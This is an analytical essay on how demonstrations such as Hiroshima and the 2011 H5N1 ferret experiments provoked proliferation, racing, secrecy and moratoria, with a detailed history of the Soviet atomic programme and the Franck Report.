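# Counterproductive Policy Reactions to Technical Demonstrations

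## What makes a reaction to a demonstration counterproductive

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee set up a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, to build a Soviet bomb.

A demonstration is a test, experiment, product or announcement that shows an audience that something can be done. The people behind it usually want something from that audience, such as a surrender, a treaty, funding or customers. The intended response is what they said, publicly or in private records, that they wanted others to do. Audiences often respond differently, and a reaction is counterproductive if the demonstration helped cause it and it set back the demonstrator's stated aim. Showing that a reaction was counterproductive therefore requires separate evidence of what caused it and what the demonstrator wanted.

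### Four forms of reaction

Most of the reactions that people describe in this way take one of four forms.

- Proliferation: rivals acquire the capability for themselves. The Soviet Union built the weapon that the United States had used.
- Racing: a party speeds up its own work because a rival is ahead, or because it believes so. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead.
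- Secrecy or restriction: a government classifies the work, or limits who may do it or have it. Three months after Hiroshima, with Congress preparing atomic legislation, a writer in the University of Chicago Magazine reported calls from all sides to keep the secret American.
- Moratorium: researchers or governments halt a kind of work, usually meaning to resume it later. Influenza laboratories paused some bird flu experiments in January 2012, after two teams had made the virus spread between ferrets.

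The forms can overlap, and one can lead to another. A country that tries to copy a rival's weapon will often race that rival as well, and a restriction in one country can push another to develop its own supply.

Secrecy can also hurt the side that imposes it. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a book chapter from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example from the Second World War. An equation he had helped to solve turned up in three unrelated military projects. Each project had its own level of classification, so none could learn from the others, and the work in effect required three independent discoveries. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, probably more. He thought an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the result to do as much damage.

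### Aim, outcome and baseline

Judging a case takes evidence on three points: what the demonstrator wanted, what followed, and what was already under way.

Documents from the time are far better evidence of what a demonstrator wanted than memoirs, since people who know the outcome tend to remember having wanted something close to it. The atomic bomb shows how much the judgement of a reaction can depend on the demonstrator's aim. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, urged the government to reveal the weapon on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) hoped that this would open the way to an international agreement against nuclear war. The government's advisers were focused on Japan. According to the history *The Manhattan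 Project*, a panel of scientists concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, and on 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, favoured using it as soon as possible and without warning. The Soviet crash programme was a serious setback to the hope of heading off an arms race, but not to the aim of making Japan surrender. The scientists who had put that hope in writing did not decide how the world would learn of the bomb.

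The reaction that followed is the easiest of the three to document if one looks for acts such as a decree, a budget, an export rule or a cancelled project. Alarm in the newspapers is a poor substitute because it often leads to no such act.

The counterfactual baseline is what would probably have happened without the demonstration. Nobody can observe it, so historians infer it from what the parties were doing beforehand. Claims that a demonstration backfired tend to be weakest on this point. For example, the bombing of Hiroshima cannot have started the Soviet nuclear effort, which was under way nearly three years earlier. On 28 September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* told the Academy of Sciences to renew its research on nuclear fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The bombing may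 still have changed the effort's size and speed.

A demonstration does not necessarily cause the reaction that follows it, because other things happen at the same time. A history of the Soviet project published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the emergency measures to the events of 1945, but adds that the war against Germany had until then absorbed all of the country's resources. The end of the war would have freed those resources anyway, so some of the bomb programme's growth might have followed from peace alone. A demonstration can also serve as a pretext for officials who have wanted a ban or a bigger budget for years. They will point to the latest alarming event, which will then appear in the public record as the reason.

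Better evidence that a demonstration caused a reaction would be a private record in which decision-makers give the demonstration as their reason, or a sharp break in a steady trend. It also helps, though such cases are rare, to compare with a similar country or firm that had the same plans and either did not see the demonstration or saw it and did nothing.

A demonstration can affect a rival's programme even if work on it had already begun. It may have determined whether the rival went ahead, or only when it did so or how much it spent. Bringing a programme forward by two years is a much smaller effect than causing the programme.

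### Whose aims count

Whether a reaction is counterproductive depends on the demonstrator's aims. This can give odd results, most clearly in dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A virologist who makes a virus more transmissible to learn how to prepare for it produces knowledge that could also help someone start an outbreak. In a policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government prohibited federal funding for some research of this type, on the ground that its potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. According to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the federal health department praised the policy. The American Society for Microbiology (now known as ASM) objected that shutting down such broadly defined categories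 of research would impede the country's ability to respond to future outbreaks.

A reaction to a demonstration is counterproductive when it works against the demonstrator's aim, even if the reaction is good policy. If an experimenter published to encourage more research, a moratorium is counterproductive relative to that aim even if it is wise, and the same moratorium can satisfy a critic. If an aggressor parades a new weapon to frighten its neighbours and they form an alliance, their reaction is counterproductive, though most people would welcome it. Conversely, a reckless industry race set off by a product launch is not counterproductive in this sense if the company wanted one.

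Aims can also conflict within one organisation. A laboratory may tell the public that it wants caution and tell investors that it wants growth, and a response that defeats one of these aims may serve the other. Anyone judging whether the response was counterproductive therefore has to say which aim they are judging it against.

### Possibility and method

Demonstrations provoke copying partly because each is an existence proof, which shows that a thing is possible even if it reveals nothing about how to do it. Wiener drew this idea from codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about an intercepted message is that it is not gibberish. People who want to frustrate codebreakers therefore mix meaningless messages in with the real ones. Wiener saw scientific research as the same kind of decoding, in which a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent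 of his way toward that answer". He concluded that the only atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built, and the United States had given that secret away.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech that nobody measured, but simple arithmetic shows why the effect can be large and when it will be small. Suppose a government thinks that a weapon is possible with probability *p*, that its own scientists would succeed with probability *q* if it is, and that success would be worth *V*. A programme costing *C* is then worthwhile when its expected return, *p* × *q* × *V*, is greater than *C*. A rival's public success raises *p* to 1 and may leave the other values unchanged. In that case, the expected return quadruples for a government that had put *p* at one in four, but rises by only about a ninth for one that had put it at nine in ten. An existence proof matters most to an audience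 that was in doubt, so the baseline for judging its effect should include what the audience already believed.

Knowledge and resources matter too. Shapin, a historian of science, also describes the possibility of the bomb as the biggest secret revealed at Hiroshima, but adds that others would need to know what the Americans knew and deploy comparable resources. Wiener was more confident that others could build a bomb, and expected able scientists and existing laboratories anywhere to do so within a few years.

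The vocabulary for this topic comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which such information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the idea works makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already published. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so anything that identifies one as potent shortens the search.

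A demonstrator who avoids giving away a method may still draw attention to a possibility. Truman announced the Hiroshima raid on 6 August 1945. Six days later the US government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account which, according to *The Manhattan Project*, aimed to satisfy public curiosity without disclosing atomic secrets. Withholding those secrets could protect only the method, because every government already knew that an atomic bomb worked.

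Silence afterwards doesn't reliably undo the damage either. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and invest more in it. A mild example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book of intelligence memoirs that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. However, Bostrom only catalogues the hazards and deliberately leaves aside how common or serious each one is. The fact that a demonstration created an information hazard is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

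### The security dilemma

Information can explain why a rival is able to follow, or thinks it can, but the rival's motive needs a separate explanation. The usual starting point is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), which defines the dilemma as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened other countries whether or not Britain meant it to.

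Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag, but one who leaves to chase a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Each hunter most wants everyone to cooperate, and least wants to be left waiting for the stag after another has run off. Among states, cooperating means staying disarmed, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. Every state may prefer general restraint and still arm for fear that another will. How strong this fear is depends largely on how bad it would be to be without weapons that others have. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive even a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

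A demonstration can feed this fear, since it shows that a rival has a new capability without making the rival's intentions clear. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy that make matters worse. Leaders who know that their own arms are defensive assume that everyone else knows it too. When another state objects or arms in reply, they conclude that it must be aggressive, because an innocent state would have had nothing to fear. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, when he said that any nation which thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues.

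The security dilemma applies only to rivals that mainly want to be safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 reassessment of Jervis's article, stresses that the central puzzle is how states with compatible goals come to compete. A state bent on conquest, or a company seeking a market, may race for reasons that reassurance would not remove. Jervis saw the danger of applying the idea too freely, as when British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

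The remedy depends on whether a rival is responding to information or to fear. The natural way to prevent copying is to hold the demonstration back, whereas Jervis recommends reassurance for a fearful rival, which can mean inspection, or breaking a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Franck and colleagues had already considered both approaches in 1945. If an agreement was possible, they argued, America should show the bomb openly and offer to renounce it, since a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then suddenly used it would struggle to win anyone's trust. Without an agreement, they expected the arms race to be on in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". If no agreement was possible, they therefore wanted America to delay any demonstration for as long as it could, so that other nations would enter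 the race reluctantly and without definite knowledge that the bomb worked.

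## The Soviet crash programme after Trinity and Hiroshima

When Franck and colleagues argued in June 1945 for keeping other nations in doubt about the bomb, the Soviet government had already held a British report on how to build one for more than three and a half years. The effect of the American demonstrations that summer depends on what Moscow already knew and was doing.

### The project before Hiroshima

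Much of what follows comes from the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Holloway is a Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*. Soviet physicists were strong in nuclear physics before the war. Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions under which a nuclear chain reaction would occur. They calculated in a paper that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, but the German invasion stopped them from publishing it.

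In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. Churchill decided to go ahead, and Roosevelt approved further American work in October. A Soviet agent's copy of the report reached Moscow that same month, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and a weapon three years away was of little use. Beria also suspected a trap because the material from agents in Britain seemed too good. Having the information was therefore not enough to start a programme.

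Stalin's order of September 1942 started a Soviet atomic programme on a laboratory scale. The decree, in the Wilson Center's translation, called for a special nuclear laboratory, one experimental centrifuge, and enough separated uranium-235 for physics research. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge early in 1943 and had great trouble recruiting people during the war. In September 1944 he complained to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory", and that foreign governments had concentrated scientific and engineering power on an unprecedented scale (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). Beria took over the project at the end of that year, and it began to move faster.

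In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about a thousand people, perhaps fewer. That month a Soviet mission went to Germany to look for the remains of the German atomic project, and Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The Soviet effort was therefore growing before any atomic bomb had exploded, but it was small and had low priority.

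### Trinity, Potsdam and Hiroshima

The United States then revealed the bomb in three steps, and only the last was public. The first was the Trinity test, held in secret in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on about 10 July, with an expected yield equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin apparently received this report just before leaving for Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Truman and Churchill. Holloway knows of no good evidence of when Stalin learned that the test had worked.

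On 24 July, after a session at Potsdam, Truman mentioned a new weapon to Stalin. No official record of the exchange has been found, and the State Department's *Editor's Note* compares four memoirs. Truman recalled that Stalin showed no special interest, but said he was glad to hear of the weapon and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, recalled Truman saying that he had told Stalin about a new bomb and that the United States would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, gathered from Truman that Stalin had not understood what he was referring to. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. Two other accounts contradict Truman's. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, heard only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

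The American accounts are less independent than they look, since Byrnes and Leahy were both passing on what Truman had told them. Leahy's impression was also badly wrong, because Stalin had signed orders expanding the Soviet project and knew what an atomic bomb was. Zhukov, Molotov and Gromyko later wrote that Stalin said at Potsdam that the Soviet project had to speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. If they remembered correctly, he had decided to speed it up before Hiroshima. But they wrote their memoirs knowing what came next, and Stalin's conduct at the time doesn't support them very well. He was eager to enter the war against Japan before it ended, because his allies had promised him territory for doing so, yet he did not move the date of his attack after Truman's hint.

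After Hiroshima, Stalin brought forward the Soviet attack on Japan by forty-eight hours. On 8 August he discussed the bomb with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to the American record, reproduced in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Stalin said that Soviet scientists had also tried to make a bomb but had not succeeded. He agreed that the bomb could mean the end of war and aggressors, but said the secret would have to be well kept. On 20 August he signed the decree that set up Beria's committee.

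The public use of the bomb is the most likely cause of the crash programme. Espionage reports of the coming test had coincided with a request for only 400 staff, and no known order to accelerate followed Truman's hint to Stalin at Potsdam. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bombing came only thirteen days after that hint, and Stalin may have decided at Potsdam to accelerate but not yet acted.

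Hiroshima mattered a great deal to the Soviet government, even though it already had spies inside the Manhattan Project. The bombing can have taught Kurchatov little, because he needed little persuading that a bomb was possible. But Beria distrusted both his agents and his scientists, and the destroyed city convinced him and others like him, who controlled the resources, that a bomb worked. It also made them value having one more. The agents had expected the plutonium device to yield 5 kilotons, whereas *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents, gives about 21 for the weapon of that type dropped on Nagasaki. Stalin and the leadership also basically saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*.

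### The decree of 20 August 1945

The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee put nine men in charge of the bomb, with Beria as chairman. The other members included Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's senior lieutenants, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, Gosplan. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as People's Commissar of Munitions to manage the new industry. The only scientists among the nine were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had spent about twelve years at Cambridge. Most of the scientists sat on a separate Technical Council, which examined research plans and designs before they reached Beria.

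The committee was to supervise everything from research to the production of a bomb, including geological surveys for uranium at home and the exploitation of deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. A new body under Vannikov, the First Main Directorate, would run the institutes and factories, and the committee had ten days to propose which existing ones the directorate should take over. Money came through a special budget heading. Unlike other state bodies, the directorate and its enterprises did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. Without special permission from the State Defense Committee, nobody outside the directorate could interfere in its work or ask for information about it.

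The last of the decree's thirteen points ordered Beria to organise foreign intelligence to get fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and gave him authority over all the intelligence agencies for this purpose. The order strengthened an effort that was already working well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, supplied data on plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have measured themselves because they had no plutonium. He apparently also supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

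The text of the decree does not mention Hiroshima or give any reason for these measures. The evidence that the bombing caused them is the decree's timing and the jump from a request for 400 people to the creation of a new branch of industry. This evidence is good, but weaker than a private statement of motive would be.

### From the decree to the test

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and to spare no expense. Although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated European Russia, officials now called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents. The first obstacle was uranium, and in August 1945 the leadership did not know where to find enough. Soviet prospectors did not discover until 1946 how large the deposits were in the Erzgebirge, mountains in the Soviet zone of Germany. Eastern Europe went on to supply most of the uranium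 for the early project.

Kurchatov's first schedule aimed at a bomb in 1947. The Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) sets out the formal deadlines, using the code name "jet engines" for the bombs. The new weapons laboratory was to submit a plutonium bomb for ground tests by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June. It missed both dates. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to be quick. The plutonium bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, more than a year and a half after its deadline, although Americans thought the Soviets had built it astonishingly fast.

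According to official figures, over 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project in 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 more worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and production plants. The workforce was several hundred times the size it had been in early 1945, but this increase overstates the reaction to Hiroshima, because by 1951 the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb and was building up an arsenal and developing a hydrogen bomb.

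Holloway thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even without Hiroshima, and Stalin's other spending supports this. He expected a new world war in twenty or thirty years, once Germany and Japan had recovered, so the Soviet Union also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, none of which Hiroshima had demonstrated. Some kind of atomic programme would have fitted the same plan. The bombing probably determined the programme's priority and speed, and without it a Soviet bomb would have come later, though nobody can say with any confidence how much later.

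The record is clearer for the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, but Beria was busy with the coming test of the atomic bomb and did not act. He still had not acted at the end of January 1950, when Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them about three weeks later. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the Soviet Union needed this powerful new weapon because the enemy was going to have it. An announcement, without a test, was enough to advance a project that Soviet scientists had already recommended without success.

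The first full American thermonuclear test, in November 1952, had a yield of ten megatons, hundreds of times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet officials paid it only limited attention, though some historians had supposed that it spurred the Soviet effort on. A memorandum to the Soviet leadership, written after Stalin's death in 1953, gives no figure for the yield and shows that officials were unsure whether the test had been thermonuclear at all.

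### Byrnes's hope of leverage

A faster Soviet programme worked against the aims of Americans who hoped the bomb would give them power over Moscow, of whom Byrnes is the best-known example. He held no public office in the spring of 1945, but Truman sent Leo Szilard to see him at his home in South Carolina. Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who soon afterwards helped write the Franck Report, wanted the government to settle its postwar policy before revealing the bomb.

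In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled warning Byrnes that using the bomb against Japan might soon make Russia an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, there was no uranium in Russia, and that Congress would want to see something for the two billion dollars spent. Soviet troops had moved into Hungary and Romania, and Byrnes thought Russia might be "more manageable" if American military power impressed it. Szilard shared the concern about Soviet behaviour but was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would improve it. He feared that doing so would start an arms race that might destroy both countries.

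Szilard recorded this account on tape some fifteen years later, when the arms race was well under way, and it reflects well on him. He had not always held this view of using the bomb. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy, describes a letter of January 1944 in which he urged faster work, arguing that the public would not make the sacrifices needed for peace unless atomic weapons were used in the war.

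Documents from 1945 show, however, that other senior officials shared Byrnes's hope that the bomb would make the Soviet government give way. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary in May that America held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, and that the bomb would be the "master card" of its diplomacy. Historians disagree, as Burr explains, about how far this hope influenced the decision to use the bomb. Gar Alperovitz uses such passages to argue that intimidating the Soviets was one reason for it, while others think that Truman wanted above all to end the war and saw any influence over Moscow as a bonus.

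James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would win concessions from the Soviet Union, but it had roughly the opposite effect. In Holloway's account, Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb for political pressure. He decided to build one as fast as possible and, in the meantime, to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage by refusing to look frightened. He accused Molotov, his foreign minister, of being too soft on the West. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The urge to appear tough was not the only source of Soviet intransigence, since the allies were already quarrelling over Poland, but it gave Stalin a reason to avoid concessions.

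### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The confidence of men like Byrnes depended partly on how long they expected the American monopoly to last. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects the estimates that circulated in Washington and among the scientists. Some of them appear below, with the Franck Report's forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time allowed | Implied date |
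|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | possibly 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
| Bethe and Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | probably 5 years, at least 2 | mid-1953, earliest mid-1950 |
| *First Soviet test* | | | *August 1949* |

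Groves had given shorter figures earlier that autumn, about ten years in September and five to twenty in October. He knew as much as anyone about building a bomb, and he had consulted the industrialists who built the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, found their answers in the records. One DuPont official said that Soviet workers had let the machinery in an ammonia plant pound itself to pieces. Union Carbide's vice president thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont's president, whose company had built the plutonium works, said at least four or five. His estimate was by far the best guide, since the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, but Groves became more confident in his own longer figure. In 1948 he was still telling the public that the Soviets would need at least a decade to build a bomb, even with the complete American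 blueprints.

Groves also had a secret reason for confidence. An organisation under his control had cornered about 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. As he had predicted, shortages of uranium and industrial capacity delayed the Soviet programme most. But according to Gordin, he wrongly assumed that the Soviet economy would operate under normal conditions. Stalin could deprive civilian industry of resources, strip factories from Eastern Europe and put hundreds of thousands of people to work on uranium without fearing unrest.

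The Franck Report came closer. Its technical premises were that the basic science was common knowledge, that Russian physicists had understood the implications by 1940, and that nobody could corner the raw materials. The first two were right, as the work of Zeldovich and Khariton shows. For the third, Franck and colleagues argued that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land and had a sphere of influence beyond its borders, was very unlikely to lack large uranium reserves. This was also right, although the shortage was worse at first than they implied, and the territory beyond the borders mattered more.

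The Franck Report's timing was good for the first Soviet bomb but poor for what followed. It predicted that other nations would need eight to ten years to catch up with the United States if it kept working hard, but in about 1954, nine years on, the Soviet stockpile was roughly a tenth of the American one. The success of its shorter forecast, that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, is also somewhat uncertain. Gordin points out that most forecasters of the time did not specify what they were predicting, and "overcoming a head start" could mean a first test or a usable arsenal.

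These technical premises imply only that the Soviet Union could build a bomb within a few years. To predict a race, the report also needed premises about how governments would behave. One was that doubt would hold them back until a demonstration removed it. The committee did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and it thought Moscow was guessing much more than it was. The committee's prediction on this point was still correct, because the Soviet Union moved slowly before Hiroshima and began its crash programme two weeks after the bombing.

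Another political premise has held up less well. The report asserted that only lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement, because every nation, including Russia, must dread nuclear war and therefore want an agreement to prevent it. But a government that dreads nuclear war can still want its own bomb, and Stalin wanted one. The report also held that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. This may be true, but it is hard to test because there was so little trust to begin with.

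The government made little use of the report. According to *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005), it is unclear how much officials discussed it, and neither the Interim Committee nor its scientific panel seriously considered its recommendations on international control.

### Operation Crossroads

In July 1946, a year after the Franck Report proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb on a barren island, the American army and navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, after moving its 167 inhabitants elsewhere. The tests superficially resembled the proposed demonstration. Each member of the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission could send two observers, and the Soviet Union did so.

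The National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, traces the tests to the navy's worry that atomic weapons might make it obsolete. The navy wanted to know what the bomb did to ships, which was quite different from the purpose the Chicago scientists had in mind. More than ninety target vessels lay in the lagoon. The navy stressed the "defensive" side of the operation in a huge publicity campaign, and to support that message the government invited foreign observers. Critics were not persuaded, and Senator Scott Lucas warned of a "grandiose display of atomic power". Truman postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July because it clashed with the talks on international control.

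The delay barely improved the timing. Makhijani notes in *The Atom Bomb visits Bikini* that the tests began just two weeks after the United States presented the Baruch plan, under which it would give up its bombs only once it was sure that no one else had any. Some Americans thought a show of strength would help the plan succeed. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime adviser on the bomb, argued that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control if America stayed strong and kept making bombs.

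One of the two Soviet observers was Semyon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet project. On the ship he talked at length to Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-speaking American biologist, who wrote the conversation down in his diary that night. The National Security Archive's *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946), an American official's summary, records that Alexandrov called the tests "a show to frighten the Soviets" and saw no other purpose in them. He thought both tests had failed. The first bomb had missed its aiming point and sunk few ships, and many of the reporters had been disappointed too. He said the Soviet Union was not afraid and could easily bomb American cities.

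This is weak evidence of what Stalin thought. A Soviet official was unlikely to admit fear to an American government employee, and Galtsoff suspected a deliberate bluff. There is also no sign that the tests sped up the Soviet programme. The resolution that set its deadlines is dated 21 June 1946, ten days before the first explosion. Alexandrov also said that his government would never accept the Baruch plan because, under its terms, the Americans would keep their plants, materials and experience while everyone else went without. He might well have said the same if the tests had not taken place.

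Crossroads was supposed to impress the Soviet Union, but it did help the Soviet project in one small, practical way, by giving Beria a witness who could check that his scientists were not deceiving him. The other observer, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, stood some kilometres from the first Soviet explosion in 1949. Shortly afterwards Beria drove up and asked him whether it had looked like what he saw in 1946.

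The tests were not a fair trial of the Franck proposal. They took place after Hiroshima, so they could not first reveal the weapon in the considerate way the scientists wanted, and they came with no unconditional offer to renounce it. Still, they show that a remote site and foreign guests were not enough to make a demonstration reassuring.

### Bohr's case for openness

If secrecy and surprise caused the trouble, telling the Soviet Union earlier might have avoided it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for this during the war. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he knew that the Russians had been aware of the American work since 1942, was convinced that they would spare no effort to catch up, and favoured full publicity and international cooperation. In a later open letter to the United Nations, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation reproduces, he wrote that openness would "in itself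 promote international understanding" and so prepare the way for lasting cooperation.

Churchill rejected the idea outright. When he and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed that the suggestion of informing the world "is not accepted" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to the note reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Others close to the project were beginning to agree with parts of Bohr's view. Later that month Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, warned Stimson of a global arms race and of the need for international inspection. By June 1945 even the Interim Committee was recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, a step Byrnes had at first opposed. Truman's remark at Potsdam disclosed much less than the committee had recommended.

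A good argument for openness is that it would have given away little, since Soviet spies had already obtained much of what mattered. Secrecy was mostly keeping the American public and Congress in the dark. But because Stalin would have been hearing what he already knew, openness could have helped only as a gesture.

Holloway began *Stalin and the Bomb* "very much of the Niels Bohr view" and finished it unconvinced. Bohr thought the leaders could come to see the weapon as a common threat and cooperate because of it. Holloway finds it very hard to imagine Stalin thinking this way, and notes that Truman didn't. He also doubts that Stalin would have seen disclosure of the American bomb project as friendly. If the Americans had announced the project but withheld the details, Stalin would probably have taken this as a threat, as the security dilemma would suggest. Full sharing might have avoided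 this, but it would have helped him build a bomb sooner.

That judgement can't be proved, because Stalin left few records of his private reasoning, but it fits what he did. He ordered work on a bomb in 1942, when the enemy was Germany, and after the war he was arming for a conflict he expected decades later, once Germany and Japan had recovered. So it seems unlikely that openness would have prevented the race. Holloway still thinks that Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice at Potsdam, told Stalin plainly about the bomb and the plan to use it on Japan, and proposed talks on how to handle it after the war. Stalin would have gone on building, but relations might have been less hostile. Stalin's conversation with Harriman in August 1945 led to no negotiations. Apart from arranging for a United Nations commission that December, the two governments held no talks on controlling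 the bomb until June 1946.

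## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the research moratoria

Bohr argued for openness about a weapon that governments had built in secret. In 2011 biologists had a similar argument about publicly funded work that two university laboratories had always meant to publish. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin in Madison had independently produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because they expect the animals to respond to the virus much as people do.

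### What the researchers wanted

By the spring of 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 602 human cases of H5N1, about 60 per cent of them fatal. Most patients had caught the virus from sick birds. As Tu explains in *Between Publishing and Perishing*, a report from a nonproliferation research centre, nobody knew how close H5N1 was to spreading efficiently from person to person, or whether it would stay as deadly if it did. Some experts thought that a virus which had infected people for more than a decade without spreading among them probably never would.

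Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed in letters published in late January 2012, arguing that no scientific evidence supported the prevailing assumptions about how likely H5N1 was to cause a pandemic. They wrote that dangerous flu strains can emerge suddenly, and that health authorities have to understand what makes them dangerous in order to watch for new ones and develop vaccines efficiently. They therefore hoped for better surveillance, faster vaccine work and an end to complacency about H5N1.

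These letters are imperfect evidence of the two men's original aims, because they wrote them while defending themselves against fierce criticism. But their funding is consistent with the aims they gave in the letters. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reports that the money came from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds this kind of research to prepare for outbreaks.

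The experiments largely achieved the last of these aims. Arturo Casadevall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand* that before 2011 nobody knew whether H5N1 had the biological capacity to spread between mammals. The two studies showed that it did, although only in ferrets. They persuaded many people that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and some of those people concluded that laboratories should stop making such viruses.

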